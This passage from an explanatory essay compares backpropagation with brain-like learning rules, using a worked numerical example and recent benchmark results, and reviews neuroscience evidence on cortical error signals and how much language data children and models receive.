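With the new weights, the outputs are 1.86 and 1.17, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.71. Any of the gradients can be checked by hand. For example, if the weight with gradient 4 rises from 1 to 1.01, the loss rises from 1 to 1.04, four times as much.

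The forward pass takes one multiplication per connection. The backward pass takes two, one to send the error back through the connection and one to multiply activity by error, which gives the connection's gradient. Computing the gradient for a trillion connections therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, including the forward pass itself, however many layers the network has. Testing the connections by changing them one at a time would take a trillion forward passes.

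### The noise in trial and error

A better form of trial and error changes all the weights at once. It adds a small random amount to each weight, up or down, and measures the loss, then does the same with the opposite changes. For weights θ, a random pattern z of plus and minus ones, and a small step ε, the estimated gradient is:

ĝ = z × [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because the same difference in loss is used to estimate the gradient for every weight. In the example above, the connection from the first input to the first hidden unit has a gradient of −0.5. Its estimate also includes the effects of the other seven weights, each with a random sign, and these add noise that is typically about 5.6 in size.

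Averaging over many random patterns reduces the noise. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) shows that with d weights and n patterns, the squared error of the estimate is about (d − 1)/n times the squared size of the gradient. A network with a trillion weights would need about a trillion patterns per update just to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient. Larger networks need more patterns, and each pattern takes more computation to test, so the computation per update grows with the square of the network's size.

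Node perturbation reduces the noise by varying the activity of units instead of the weights. Once the algorithm has estimated a unit's error, it can multiply that error by the activity on each incoming connection, as backpropagation does. In the example, it would estimate four errors instead of eight gradients.

*Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks* (Werfel, Xie and Seung, 2004) compares how fast gradient descent, node perturbation and weight perturbation train a single layer of linear units. The largest usable learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of quantities that vary at random. With N inputs and M outputs, node perturbation therefore learns M times more slowly than gradient descent, and weight perturbation N × M times more slowly. All three learn equally fast if the learning rate is tiny, because their updates are the same on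 average, but noise prevents the two perturbation methods from safely taking steps as large as those of gradient descent.

A network with 100 layers of 100,000 units has 10 million units and a trillion connections. Werfel and colleagues did not show that the same rule holds for deep networks, but if it does, node perturbation would be 10 million times slower than backpropagation and weight perturbation a trillion times slower. A training run that takes three months with backpropagation would then take 2.5 million years with node perturbation and 250 billion years with weight perturbation.

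The same arithmetic makes it unlikely that the brain learns mainly by trial and error with one shared reward signal. The brain has about 40 times as many neurons as a lifetime has seconds. Learning would be much less noisy if small groups of neurons each had their own signal.

### Language models trained without gradients

Random perturbation works surprisingly well for adjusting a language model that backpropagation has already trained. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, used it to train OPT-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. After 70 updates, the model's accuracy was 3.1% higher than with backpropagation. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used a version of evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of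 a model and move its weights toward those of the better copies. In 12 hours on 32 GPUs, they raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%. However, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) warns that models trained this way can lose earlier abilities.

These results don't contradict the theory. A trained model probably needs to change in only a few respects to do a new task, so most possible changes to its billions of weights hardly matter. Pretraining has to build everything from random weights, and *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) reports that gradients estimated from forward passes fail there.

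With enough computing power, perturbation can pretrain a very small model. Sarkar and colleagues trained a network with six layers of 256 units to predict text one character at a time, using up to 1,048,576 random variations per update. Its loss reached 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a model trained with backpropagation. But its training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the two models had different designs. The backpropagation model also used plain gradient descent rather than AdamW, the more effective variant that developers normally use for language models.

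To reduce the noise in pretraining, Chaubard and colleagues split a model into separate experts, each with its own data and loss, so that random changes to one expert add no noise to another's estimate. Two experts with 8.44 million parameters in total reached 2.5 bits per byte in about 150 GPU-hours, while a single model of that size reached 2.9 to 3.0. Chaubard and colleagues' version of Sarkar's method reached 3.2. The experts cannot learn from each other, however, and 8.44 million parameters is about a hundred-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model.

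### Why a brain could not copy the algorithm exactly

If perturbation is too slow, the brain probably needs something closer to a gradient. In the late 1980s, Francis Crick and others argued that the brain could not compute a gradient by backpropagation. The numerical example illustrates three of the main obstacles.

The most serious problem is weight transport. To calculate the first hidden unit's error, the algorithm reused 0.5 and 1, the strengths of the connections from that unit to the outputs. A computer can use these stored numbers to send errors backward, but synapses carry signals only one way. The brain would need a second set of connections running backward, with strengths that kept matching the first set as both changed.

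Errors can also be negative, like the hidden error of −0.5, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, count this among the weaker objections, since a brain could represent a negative error as activity below some baseline. They see a bigger problem in the way backpropagation sends errors along a path that doesn't affect the neurons' ordinary activity, which does not fit known forms of feedback in the brain.

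The third obstacle is that backpropagation works in separate phases. The hidden activities of 2 and 1 must stay available until the errors arrive. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) counts the separate phases against the algorithm because neural circuits run continuously, without clearly distinct periods for acting and learning.

### Feedback alignment and target propagation

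Feedback alignment avoids weight transport by sending errors back through fixed random connections, which don't have to match the forward weights. Suppose these connections in the example have strengths of 1 and 0.5 into the first hidden unit, and 0.5 and −1 into the second. The hidden errors become 0.5 and 1.5 instead of −0.5 and 2. The first has the wrong sign, but the update as a whole is still within about 26 degrees of the right direction, so the loss still falls.

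The match between the forward and feedback weights then tends to improve. As the random feedback changes the lower weights, it leaves a trace of its pattern in the hidden activity. The upper weights learn from the product of hidden activity and output error, so they gradually come to resemble the feedback weights without being copied from them. In a variant called direct feedback alignment, random connections carry the output error straight to every layer.

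Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors. In the example, the hidden units would need activities of 2 and 0 to produce the correct outputs of 1 and 2. The first already has an activity of 2, so only the second needs to change, and its incoming connections can adjust using information available at that unit. The network finds such targets by training a separate set of feedback connections to reverse each layer's computation.

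The approach has trouble with classification. If the network labels photographs as one of 1,000 kinds of object, the desired output is the same for every photograph of a beagle. This output contains too little information to determine good targets for thousands of hidden units, which should respond differently to different beagles. Difference target propagation corrects for errors in the reversal, but its original version used an ordinary gradient to set the targets for the last hidden layer.

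Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton, ran the first serious test of these rules at scale, using ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their main networks, like a brain, did not share weights between different parts of an image. Backpropagation misclassified 71.4% of test images, feedback alignment 93.1% and the best version of target propagation 98.3%. Guessing would misclassify 99.9%. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories), some versions of these rules had come close to backpropagation.

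They called their results "largely negative" but thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation could not work on ImageNet, because researchers had spent years tuning network designs for backpropagation. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018), published four months later, was more optimistic.

Methods that train the feedback weights have since closed most of the gap. In Kolen–Pollack learning, the forward and backward connections between two units receive the same changes and decay slightly at every step, so any initial difference between them fades. With a decay of 1% per step, less than 1% of the difference remains after 500 steps. The weight mirror method passes noise through the network and sets each feedback weight from the correlation between the units it connects. Product feedback alignment sends errors through two successive sets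 of connections, whose combined effect comes to match the forward weights.

### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation represent errors as changes in the network's ordinary activity. In a predictive coding network, the activity in one layer generates a prediction of the activity in the next. The network also computes each unit's error, the difference between its actual and predicted activity. Training holds the outputs at or near their correct values, which creates errors in the output layer. The hidden activities then shift until the sum of squared errors is as small as possible. Each connection then changes in proportion to the activity at its start and the error at its end, both of which are available locally.

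Equilibrium propagation is a more general method that works for any network that settles into a state of minimum energy. The network first settles freely. Then a weak force pulls its outputs slightly toward the correct answer, and it settles again. The difference between the two states, divided by the strength of the force, estimates the gradient, and the estimate becomes exact as the force approaches zero.

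We can check this on the eight-connection example by treating it as a predictive coding network and pulling its outputs with a strength of 0.01. The hidden activities shift from 2 to about 2.005 and from 1 to about 0.98. Dividing these shifts by −0.01 gives −0.5 and 2, the same errors that backpropagation calculated. The hidden units represent the negative error without needing negative activity.

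Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, used this combination to train a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet photographs. Earlier work had used equilibrium propagation only on a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.23% of test images, against 12.20% for the same network trained with backpropagation. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous, had an error of 15.3% on the same measure. On four smaller image sets, the two training methods performed almost equally well. Later that year, *PotentialEP* (2026) extended equilibrium propagation to models that generate images the size of those in CIFAR-10.

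These simulations run on ordinary GPUs and remove only some of the biological objections. For each image, the network needs roughly as many rounds of settling as it has layers, and Bartunov and colleagues doubt that a brain that has to act in real time could wait for any settling process. The simulated network also uses the same weights to generate its predictions and to calculate the shifts in hidden activity, so the weight transport problem remains.

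The table shows how often the first guess of a network trained with each rule was wrong on ImageNet. The networks differ between rows, so each rule is comparable only with the backpropagation result in the same row. The figures for weight mirror, Kolen–Pollack and product feedback alignment come from a survey by Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*.

| Rule | Network | Error | Backpropagation |
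|---|---|---|---|
| Target propagation | Without shared weights | 98.3% | 71.4% |
| Feedback alignment | Without shared weights | 93.1% | 71.4% |
| Weight mirror | ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Kolen–Pollack | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 22.9% |
| Product feedback alignment | ResNet-18 | 30.7–31.5% | 30.3% |
| Equilibrium propagation | VGG10 | 33.8% | 32.4% |

### Forward-forward and tests on language

Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022. It replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false data, such as an image with the wrong label. Each layer has a score, usually the sum of its squared activities, and adjusts its own weights to make the score high for real data and low for false data. No error passes between layers, so the network doesn't need to store activities or have matching feedback weights.

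This can work well on small problems. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) compares results on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories of small images. An improved version of forward-forward reached 35.7% accuracy, a conventional network of similar size reached 35.6%, and direct feedback alignment reached 32.1%.

Language is much harder. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) trained language models of five sizes with backpropagation, forward-forward, and a third rule that gives each layer its own predictor of the next token and trains the layer only on that predictor's errors. They measured performance in perplexity. A perplexity of 28 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens.

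| Parameters | Backpropagation | A predictor in each layer | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 16 million | 68 | 84 | 313 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-forward stopped improving after 51 million parameters. The other local rule kept improving but fell further behind backpropagation, trailing by about 0.27 bits per token in the smallest model and about 0.6 in the largest. With 124 million parameters, it still did slightly worse than backpropagation with 51 million, even though the larger model trained on more than twice as much text.

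Wu and colleagues identify two causes of forward-forward's failure. All layers learn at once, so each must adapt to inputs that keep changing as the layers below it change. The deeper layers also tend to produce nearly the same activity for every input. Without an error signal from above, nothing trains them to preserve distinctions that later layers will need.

One forward-forward experiment tested how much signals between layers matter, using a 12-layer network that classified CIFAR-10 images. The network was divided into blocks, and error signals could pass within a block but not between blocks. With 12 blocks of one layer each, accuracy was 53%. It rose to 68% with four blocks, 76% with two and 79% with a single block. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86%, so most of forward-forward's disadvantage in this experiment came from blocking signals between layers.

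Their study did not test predictive coding fairly on language, because the version it used left out the settling process. In an August 2026 review of the field, Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on GPT-class language models.

### Credit across time

Speech, movement and text unfold over time, so a learner may also have to work out which earlier activity caused a later error. The standard method for networks that carry information from one moment to the next is backpropagation through time, which stores the network's state at every step and then works backward through the whole sequence. A brain is even less likely to do this than to use ordinary backpropagation.

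A simple alternative to backpropagation strengthens a synapse when an incoming spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it when the order is reversed. In their survey, Al Mubasher and Awad report that a network of 6,400 neurons using this rule reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits. But the rule uses no information about whether a change helped the network's final output.

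In e-prop, each synapse keeps a fading record of its recent activity, and a signal sent back from the outputs turns these records into changes in strength. The network therefore doesn't have to replay its past activity, but the signal is different for each neuron and something has to calculate it. Al Mubasher and Awad report that e-prop came close to backpropagation through time on speech sounds and two Atari games. Another rule in their survey, dendritic localized learning, trained several kinds of network competitively, including transformers, but only on CIFAR images and small parts of ImageNet.

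*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a language model partly inspired by the brain and reports a preliminary experiment in training it without backpropagation through time. The model could still predict text to some extent, but its loss on English in translation tasks rose from about 0.65 to between 0.75 and 1.05, and it could no longer match concepts between languages. Its designers had not adapted it to this kind of training, so a model built for it might do better.

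### Prospective configuration

So far, the most successful brain-like rules are those that imitate backpropagation most closely. Song, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024) that imitation is the wrong goal. They point out that earlier researchers made predictive coding and similar networks resemble backpropagation by preventing neural activity from changing much before the weights did. In their proposal, prospective configuration, the activity first settles into a pattern that would produce the right answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time.

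We can calculate the difference for a tiny network in which one input feeds one hidden unit, which feeds two outputs. Every weight and activity is 1. Suppose the first output should have been 0 and the second is correct. Backpropagation reduces the weight into the hidden unit, which also lowers the second output. If the update lowers the first output to 0.85, the second falls to 0.92.

Under prospective configuration, the outputs are fixed at 0 and 1, and the hidden activity settles at two-thirds, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. At that level, the second output's weight is too low to produce 1, so the rule raises it slightly and lowers the other two weights. An update that brings the first output down to 0.85 leaves the second at 0.97. The error in the second output is about a third of what backpropagation causes when it makes the same correction to the first.

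Less damage should matter most when a learner can't revisit old examples. Song and colleagues report that prospective configuration learned better than backpropagation with little data, in changing environments, on several tasks learned in turn, and in reinforcement learning, where the only feedback is a reward. These conditions resemble human learning more than a language model's training does. However, the experiments were small. No one had trained a predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet before 2026, when Kerjan and colleagues did so by pulling on the outputs so weakly that the rule closely approximated backpropagation. It remains unclear whether the advantages Song and colleagues found would persist in a large network.

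### Invented rules and the brain's own rule

Hinton's fourth premise is that backpropagation is a better learning algorithm than the brain's. Simulations support the narrower claim that backpropagation beats every thoroughly tested local rule when a large network learns from a large fixed dataset on ordinary computer hardware. It needs far less computation than random perturbation, and it does much better on language than the local rules that Wu and colleagues compared.

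The test conditions favor backpropagation, though. GPUs are good at the large matrix multiplications it needs and bad at the scattered, continuous updates that many local rules require. Researchers also chose today's network designs for working well with backpropagation. And most benchmarks let a network train on the same data many times and measure only its final accuracy, which hides any advantage in learning from a few examples or retaining old skills.

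Results on ImageNet also suggest that the failure of one brain-like rule is weak evidence about the brain. In 2018, the best such rule that Bartunov and colleagues tested trailed backpropagation by 22 percentage points. Later rules trail it by between half a point and two points, so the earlier gap reflected the rules available at the time more than the brain's limits. As Huszár objected to Hinton, a better rule may not have been discovered yet.

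Bartunov and colleagues also point out that people master complex tasks that have little to do with anything their ancestors evolved to do, which suggests that the brain has a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm. If that algorithm computes something close to a gradient, as weight mirrors and equilibrium propagation do, it may be about as good as backpropagation at assigning credit, and the difference in knowledge per connection would need another explanation.

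The benchmarks are also limited because they measure accuracy and perplexity, while Hinton's argument is about how many bits each rule stores per connection. Researchers could measure this by repeating the invented-biography experiment with equilibrium propagation or a weight mirror instead of backpropagation. If the network still stored 2 bits per parameter, high storage density would not be special to backpropagation. If it stored far less, that would be the first direct support for Hinton's premise, though the comparison would still cover only rules that people have invented.

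## What recordings from brains show about learning signals

Recordings from mice show that some neurons in the cortex receive signals that depend on whether their own activity helps or hinders the animal in a task. Theories in which the brain approximates backpropagation predict such signals, but so do some rival theories, and nobody has yet traced an error signal backward through several layers of a brain. Hinton's fourth premise requires the brain's algorithm to be worse than backpropagation. The recordings don't show that it is worse, and they are evidence against the simplest reason it might be, which is that the cortex learns only from one reward signal shared by all its neurons.

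### Feedback that changes activity

The cortex has many feedback connections, which run from later areas back to earlier ones. In backpropagation, errors travel backward without affecting the network's activity, whereas feedback in the brain does affect how neurons fire. Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, including Hinton, turned this difference into a hypothesis in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020). They proposed that feedback changes the activity of neurons and that the change itself serves as the error signal. In its simplest form, the rule for a synapse would be:

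change in strength ∝ x × (h_after − h_before)

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, and h is the activity of the receiving neuron before and after feedback arrives. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second when a picture appears and 22 times a second once feedback reaches it. The difference is positive, so the active synapses grow stronger. If feedback lowers the rate to 18, they weaken. Because the sign comes from the difference between two rates, neurons don't need negative firing rates. Equilibrium propagation works on the same principle.

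If the hypothesis is right, feedback should raise the activity of some neurons and lower that of others, depending on what would improve the result. Synapses should respond to changes in activity more than to its overall level. An animal should also stop learning if an experimenter blocks only the feedback.

### Dopamine and the cerebellum

The best-known teaching signal in the brain is much less specific. Neurons in the midbrain release more dopamine when a reward is better than expected, and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. Dopamine therefore conveys an error about the outcome as a whole. Each dopamine neuron's axon branches widely and reaches a huge number of synapses, whether or not they contributed to the outcome. In MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026), the neuroscientist Mark Harnett called this kind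 of learning inefficient because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal". Node perturbation has the same weakness.

Dopamine neurons differ somewhat in what they respond to, so "one signal" is a simplification. Feedback could also fall between one signal broadcast to all neurons and a separate signal for each. *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment* simulates a network in which only a few cells receive feedback directly and the neuromodulator then spreads to their neighbors.

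The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, has a more specific arrangement. Each of its Purkinje cells has many synapses that bring information about the situation, plus a strong connection from a single climbing fiber. In the classic theory, which David Marr and James Albus developed around 1970, the climbing fiber delivers an error signal. When a rabbit hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on its eye, the puff makes certain climbing fibers fire. Their firing weakens the synapses that the tone had just activated, and after a hundred or more repetitions the rabbit blinks at the tone, before the puff arrives.

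A Purkinje cell thus seems to have its own error signal, as the perceptron's learning rule requires. But getting an error signal to a Purkinje cell is an easier problem than the one backpropagation solves, because Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellum's cortex and the climbing fibers reach them directly. No error has to pass back through intermediate layers.

Training can change a weight in an artificial network from positive to negative, whereas most synapses in the brain either excite the next neuron or inhibit it, and cannot switch. Kempner Institute's *ANN-like Synapses in the Brain Mediate Online Reinforcement Learning* describes an exception in the lateral habenula, a region that influences dopamine neurons. Some synapses onto this region release an excitatory and an inhibitory chemical together, and learning can switch their net effect from one to the other. So far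 the finding applies to one unusual pathway, not to the cortex.

### Giving neurons a known task

Even recognizing an error signal in the cortex is hard, because nobody knows what a particular neuron should have done. Valerio Francioni, who worked in Harnett's laboratory, gave the example of recording someone's brain as they learn the piano. The recording would show which neurons changed, but not which changes made the person play better.

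Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by deciding what the neurons should do. (Nature published the final version in February 2026; the numbers here come from the 2025 preprint.) In each of six mice, they chose 8 or 10 neurons and divided them at random into two equal groups. A microscope measured the neurons' activity, and a computer rotated a striped pattern on a screen in response. Activity in the first group turned the stripes toward a target angle, and activity in the second turned them away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water.

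The computer set the target so that a mouse's ordinary activity would reach it in half of the trials. The mice succeeded in 63% of trials during the first eight days and 80% during the next six. They improved mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

All the neurons were layer 5 pyramidal cells, which have their bodies deep in the cortex and a long dendrite that reaches the surface, where much of the feedback arrives. *Local processors*, a review of research on dendrites, describes a theory that a mismatch between this feedback and the ordinary input near the cell body could act as a local error signal. Francioni and colleagues therefore measured activity near both ends of the dendrite. Activity at the two ends usually rises and falls together, so they fitted a line to the two measurements and calculated how far the activity at the far end was above or below it.

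In all six mice, the first group had relatively more activity in its dendrites than the second when the stripes were turning toward the target, and relatively less when they were turning away. A shared reward signal should have affected both groups in the same way. By design, neurons in the first group also fire more when the stripes turn toward the target, but that doesn't explain the result, because the pattern persisted among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations.

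The effect was small, with the groups differing by about 0.15 standard deviations in each direction. When a computer program used the dendritic signals to predict whether a trial was about to succeed, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measurement noise probably hides part of the signal, though nobody knows how much.

Francioni and colleagues then tested whether mice need these signals to learn. In a second set of mice, they used light to activate inhibitory neurons near the surface of the cortex, which suppress the upper dendrites especially strongly. The difference between the two groups of neurons disappeared, and even after the first eight days the mice succeeded in only 56% of trials, not significantly better than chance.

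This is the weakest part of the evidence, because the treatment also reduced the rate of activity at the cell bodies by almost 80%. The researchers recalibrated the task, so it should have been no harder at the start. But a mouse whose neurons rarely fire may have less to learn from, regardless of what its dendrites receive.

The signals also differed from those in backpropagation. Under backpropagation, the signal would push the first group to be more active whenever the stripes were short of the target, and it would shrink as they got closer. In the mice, the signal depended on whether the error was growing or shrinking, not on how large it was. Francioni and colleagues note that their results could also fit target propagation. They don't know whether errors pass from one area to the next or arise separately in each, or whether the signals change synapses or only affect the neurons' activity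 at that moment.

A later experiment makes this last question more pressing. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained 22 mice to lick the left or right spout depending on a sound, then moved both spouts to the right, so that the left one partly blocked the tongue's old path to the right one. The share of "right" trials in which a mouse aimed for the right spout and hit the left one rose from 6% to 42%. The mice corrected their movement after only some of these errors. In the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, distinct activity in the upper dendrites accompanied the corrections, not the errors in general. Such a signal might help to redirect the tongue without teaching the neuron anything, although it could do both.

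### Separate error neurons or changes over time

Theorists disagree about how the cortex represents errors. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, argue that it has separate neurons for them. Experiments in humans, monkeys, mice and birds have found neural responses to mismatches between what the animal expects and what happens. In the cortex, many of these responses come from pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, above the cells that Francioni and colleagues recorded. Max and colleagues built a model in which these neurons pass errors between areas and also send them to nearby neurons in layer 5. In simulations, the model learned about as well as backpropagation.

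Their model predicts that error neurons will become less active as an animal learns, and that blocking their connections to layer 5 will stop the learning. The second prediction is more important because a neuron that responds to surprises could simply help the animal pay attention to them.

In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026), a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, argues that the same neurons represent first a prediction and then the outcome, and that the change between them is the error, so no separate error neurons are involved. The pulvinar, a part of the thalamus with extensive connections to the cortex, is central to his account. In his account, many ordinary connections from higher areas produce a prediction in the pulvinar. Then, every 100 to 200 milliseconds, a burst from a few very strong connections makes it represent what actually happened.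 The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other.

For this to work, synapses have to respond to the change. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, O'Reilly's website, predicts that whether a synapse strengthens or weakens should depend on how activity changes over time. Jang and colleagues tested this in 2026 on neurons in a laboratory preparation of brain tissue. They made the neurons on both sides of a synapse fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or a different rate for another 100 milliseconds, and repeated the pattern ten times.

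A synapse could detect the change by comparing a fast running average of activity with a slow one. In the table, the last 100 milliseconds stand in for the fast average and the full 200 for the slow one.

| First rate | Second rate | Average rate | Second rate minus average | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 50 per second | 37.5 | +12.5 | Stronger |
| 50 per second | 25 per second | 37.5 | −12.5 | Weaker |
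| 25 per second | 25 per second | 25 | 0 | No net change |
| 50 per second | 50 per second | 50 | 0 | No net change |

The results are hard to reconcile with the old idea that neurons strengthen their connection whenever they fire together. The neurons fired most when the rate stayed at 50, but the synapse didn't change. The first two patterns contain the same amount of activity in a different order, but they had opposite effects.

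This is good evidence that synapses can use the kind of signal that Lillicrap and colleagues proposed. It doesn't show that synapses receive such a signal in a living animal, because the experimenters chose the firing rates. In a brain, feedback would have to raise the firing rates of the neurons that should become more active and lower those of the others.

### Learning from a single experience

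One form of learning in the hippocampus looks very different from backpropagation. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. A neuron can become a place cell after a single plateau potential, a strong and unusually long electrical signal in its dendrites. The plateau potential strengthens synapses that were active within several seconds of it. Neuroscientists call this behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity, and Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes it as a way for the brain to learn over the timescale of everyday events.

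If a mouse runs along a track at 20 centimeters per second, different synapses onto a given neuron are active at each point. When a plateau potential occurs halfway along in a neuron that has so far been silent, it strengthens all the synapses that were active over the previous two seconds, or 40 centimeters, so on the next lap the neuron fires as the mouse approaches the same spot. The older rule, based on the order of spikes, works only if the spikes are within tens of milliseconds of each other.

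Training by gradient descent has no close counterpart to this. A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so each update moves the weights slightly. A much larger step might store a new fact at once, but it would damage the many other facts that the same weights help to store. That is why models in the biography experiments needed hundreds of exposures to fill their capacity. The hippocampus can make large changes more safely because only a small share of its neurons take part in each memory. Few-shot learning is not a close counterpart either, because it leaves the weights unchanged and its effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

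One-shot learning in the hippocampus doesn't rule out something like backpropagation in the cortex, however. In O'Reilly's view, the cortex slowly learns useful ways to represent the world, and the hippocampus builds on these by quickly learning to read out what matters at the moment. He cites evidence that the fast changes in the hippocampus are mostly temporary. In a widely held theory of memory, the hippocampus later replays experiences to the cortex, which would give the cortex many exposures to a single experience. A person could then remember an event after living through it once, even if the cortex needed as much repetition as a language model.

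The long time window could even help backpropagation-like learning. In simulations from *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025), a synapse learned correctly only if its input and the matching error signal overlapped in time. To learn reliably, the synapse had to stay ready to change for 10 to 100 times as long as the stimulus. Typical stimuli in the cortex last tens of milliseconds, so the required window is a few seconds. Recent studies that O'Reilly cites have found that layer 5 of the cortex has a mechanism similar to the one in the hippocampus, although nobody is sure what signal trains those neurons.

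### Must the cortex approximate backpropagation?

O'Reilly's main argument comes from computer science, not from recordings. He says that backpropagation is the only algorithm that has produced anything like human-level abilities, and that decades of research have found no rival that "even comes close". Because people acquire these abilities by learning, he concludes that the cortex must approximate backpropagation, and that the remaining question is how it does so.

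O'Reilly concludes from backpropagation's success that the brain must be using it, while Hinton suspects that backpropagation works so well because it is better than whatever the brain uses.

The weakness in O'Reilly's argument is that backpropagation's successes have come from training on far more text than any person encounters. Evolution may have found a different algorithm for learning from much less.

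The most developed alternative of this kind is Song and colleagues' prospective configuration, in which feedback changes neural activity substantially before any synapse changes. Max and colleagues mention a recent analysis of layer 5 neurons in living animals that fits a strong effect of feedback on activity better than a slight one. That is some evidence against the brain using a close copy of backpropagation, because a close copy would require feedback to leave activity nearly unchanged.

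O'Reilly says he would lose his main reason for thinking that the cortex uses backpropagation if someone discovered an algorithm "even more generally powerful than error backpropagation", though he considers such a discovery increasingly unlikely. His proposed mechanism is easier to refute. It would be seriously undermined if synapses in behaving animals adjusted according to the level of activity instead of the change in activity, or if silencing separate error neurons stopped an animal from learning. But the second result would support Max and colleagues, who also think that the cortex approximates backpropagation.

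People who think the brain learns by a different rule would have to change their minds if teaching signals in the cortex matched the ones backpropagation would calculate. To test this, an experimenter could let one group of neurons control a screen only through a second group, then reverse the second group's effect on the screen. If the cortex uses backpropagation, the teaching signals to the first group should eventually reverse too, in proportion to the strength of each connection between the groups.

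Even this experiment might not separate backpropagation from its closest rivals. A sharper test would be to measure changes in synapses that feed an already correct output. Backpropagation doesn't change these synapses, because the output's error is zero, but prospective configuration adjusts them in advance to compensate for changes elsewhere. No one has done either experiment in the cortex.

### What this means for the fourth premise

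If the cortex does approximate backpropagation, the difference in knowledge per connection must come mainly from something else, most obviously the amount of text. The approximation could be worse than backpropagation itself, but even a rough one would be useful. For small steps of equal length, an update that points 26 degrees away from the best direction, as in the earlier example of feedback alignment, reduces the error 90% as much as a perfect one. An update 60 degrees away reduces it half as much. Nobody has measured this angle in an animal. Francioni and colleagues found signals that differed in the right way between two groups of neurons, but they didn't measure how millions of synapses change.

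If the cortex uses a different rule, nobody can tell whether the premise is true until someone identifies that rule and compares it with backpropagation.

People have drawn optimistic conclusions about AI progress whether or not they think the brain learns by backpropagation. The forum post *Brains and backprop* calls the question a crux for AI timelines, because a brain that learned this way would suggest that AI researchers already have the essential ingredient and that the rest is engineering. Hinton expects rapid progress because AI researchers may have found something better than the brain's method.

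## How much data people and models need

Current language models train on at least 100,000 times as much text as a person hears and reads while growing up. This is the main reason to doubt that models have the better learning algorithm. People also learn through their senses, benefit from evolution, and bring existing knowledge to new tasks, which accounts for part of the difference. But even a fully trained model often needs far more practice than a person to master something new.

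### Counting a child's words

Between 2006 and 2009, 329 families in the Denver area recorded the sounds around their young children for a day at a time, with a small recorder in the child's clothing. Software estimated how many words adults spoke within about ten feet of the child, leaving out television. The average was roughly 13,000 words in 12 hours and hardly changed between the ages of five months and four years. But a family one standard deviation above the average spoke about twice as many words as a family one standard deviation below it.

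At 13,000 words a day, a child hears 4.7 million words a year and about 60 million by age 13. BabyLM, an annual competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters, uses 100 million. According to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023), that figure is based on the assumption that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, and the top of that range gives 91 million by 13. The recordings stopped at age four, so nobody measured what the same children later heard at school or read.

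In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that people hear and read 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. His hourly rate is nearly twice the one in the Denver recordings, which seems reasonable for older children who can read.

Developers of open models publish how much text they train on. A post on the forum LessWrong lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Patel gives a range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for frontier models in general.

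### From a thousandfold to a millionfold

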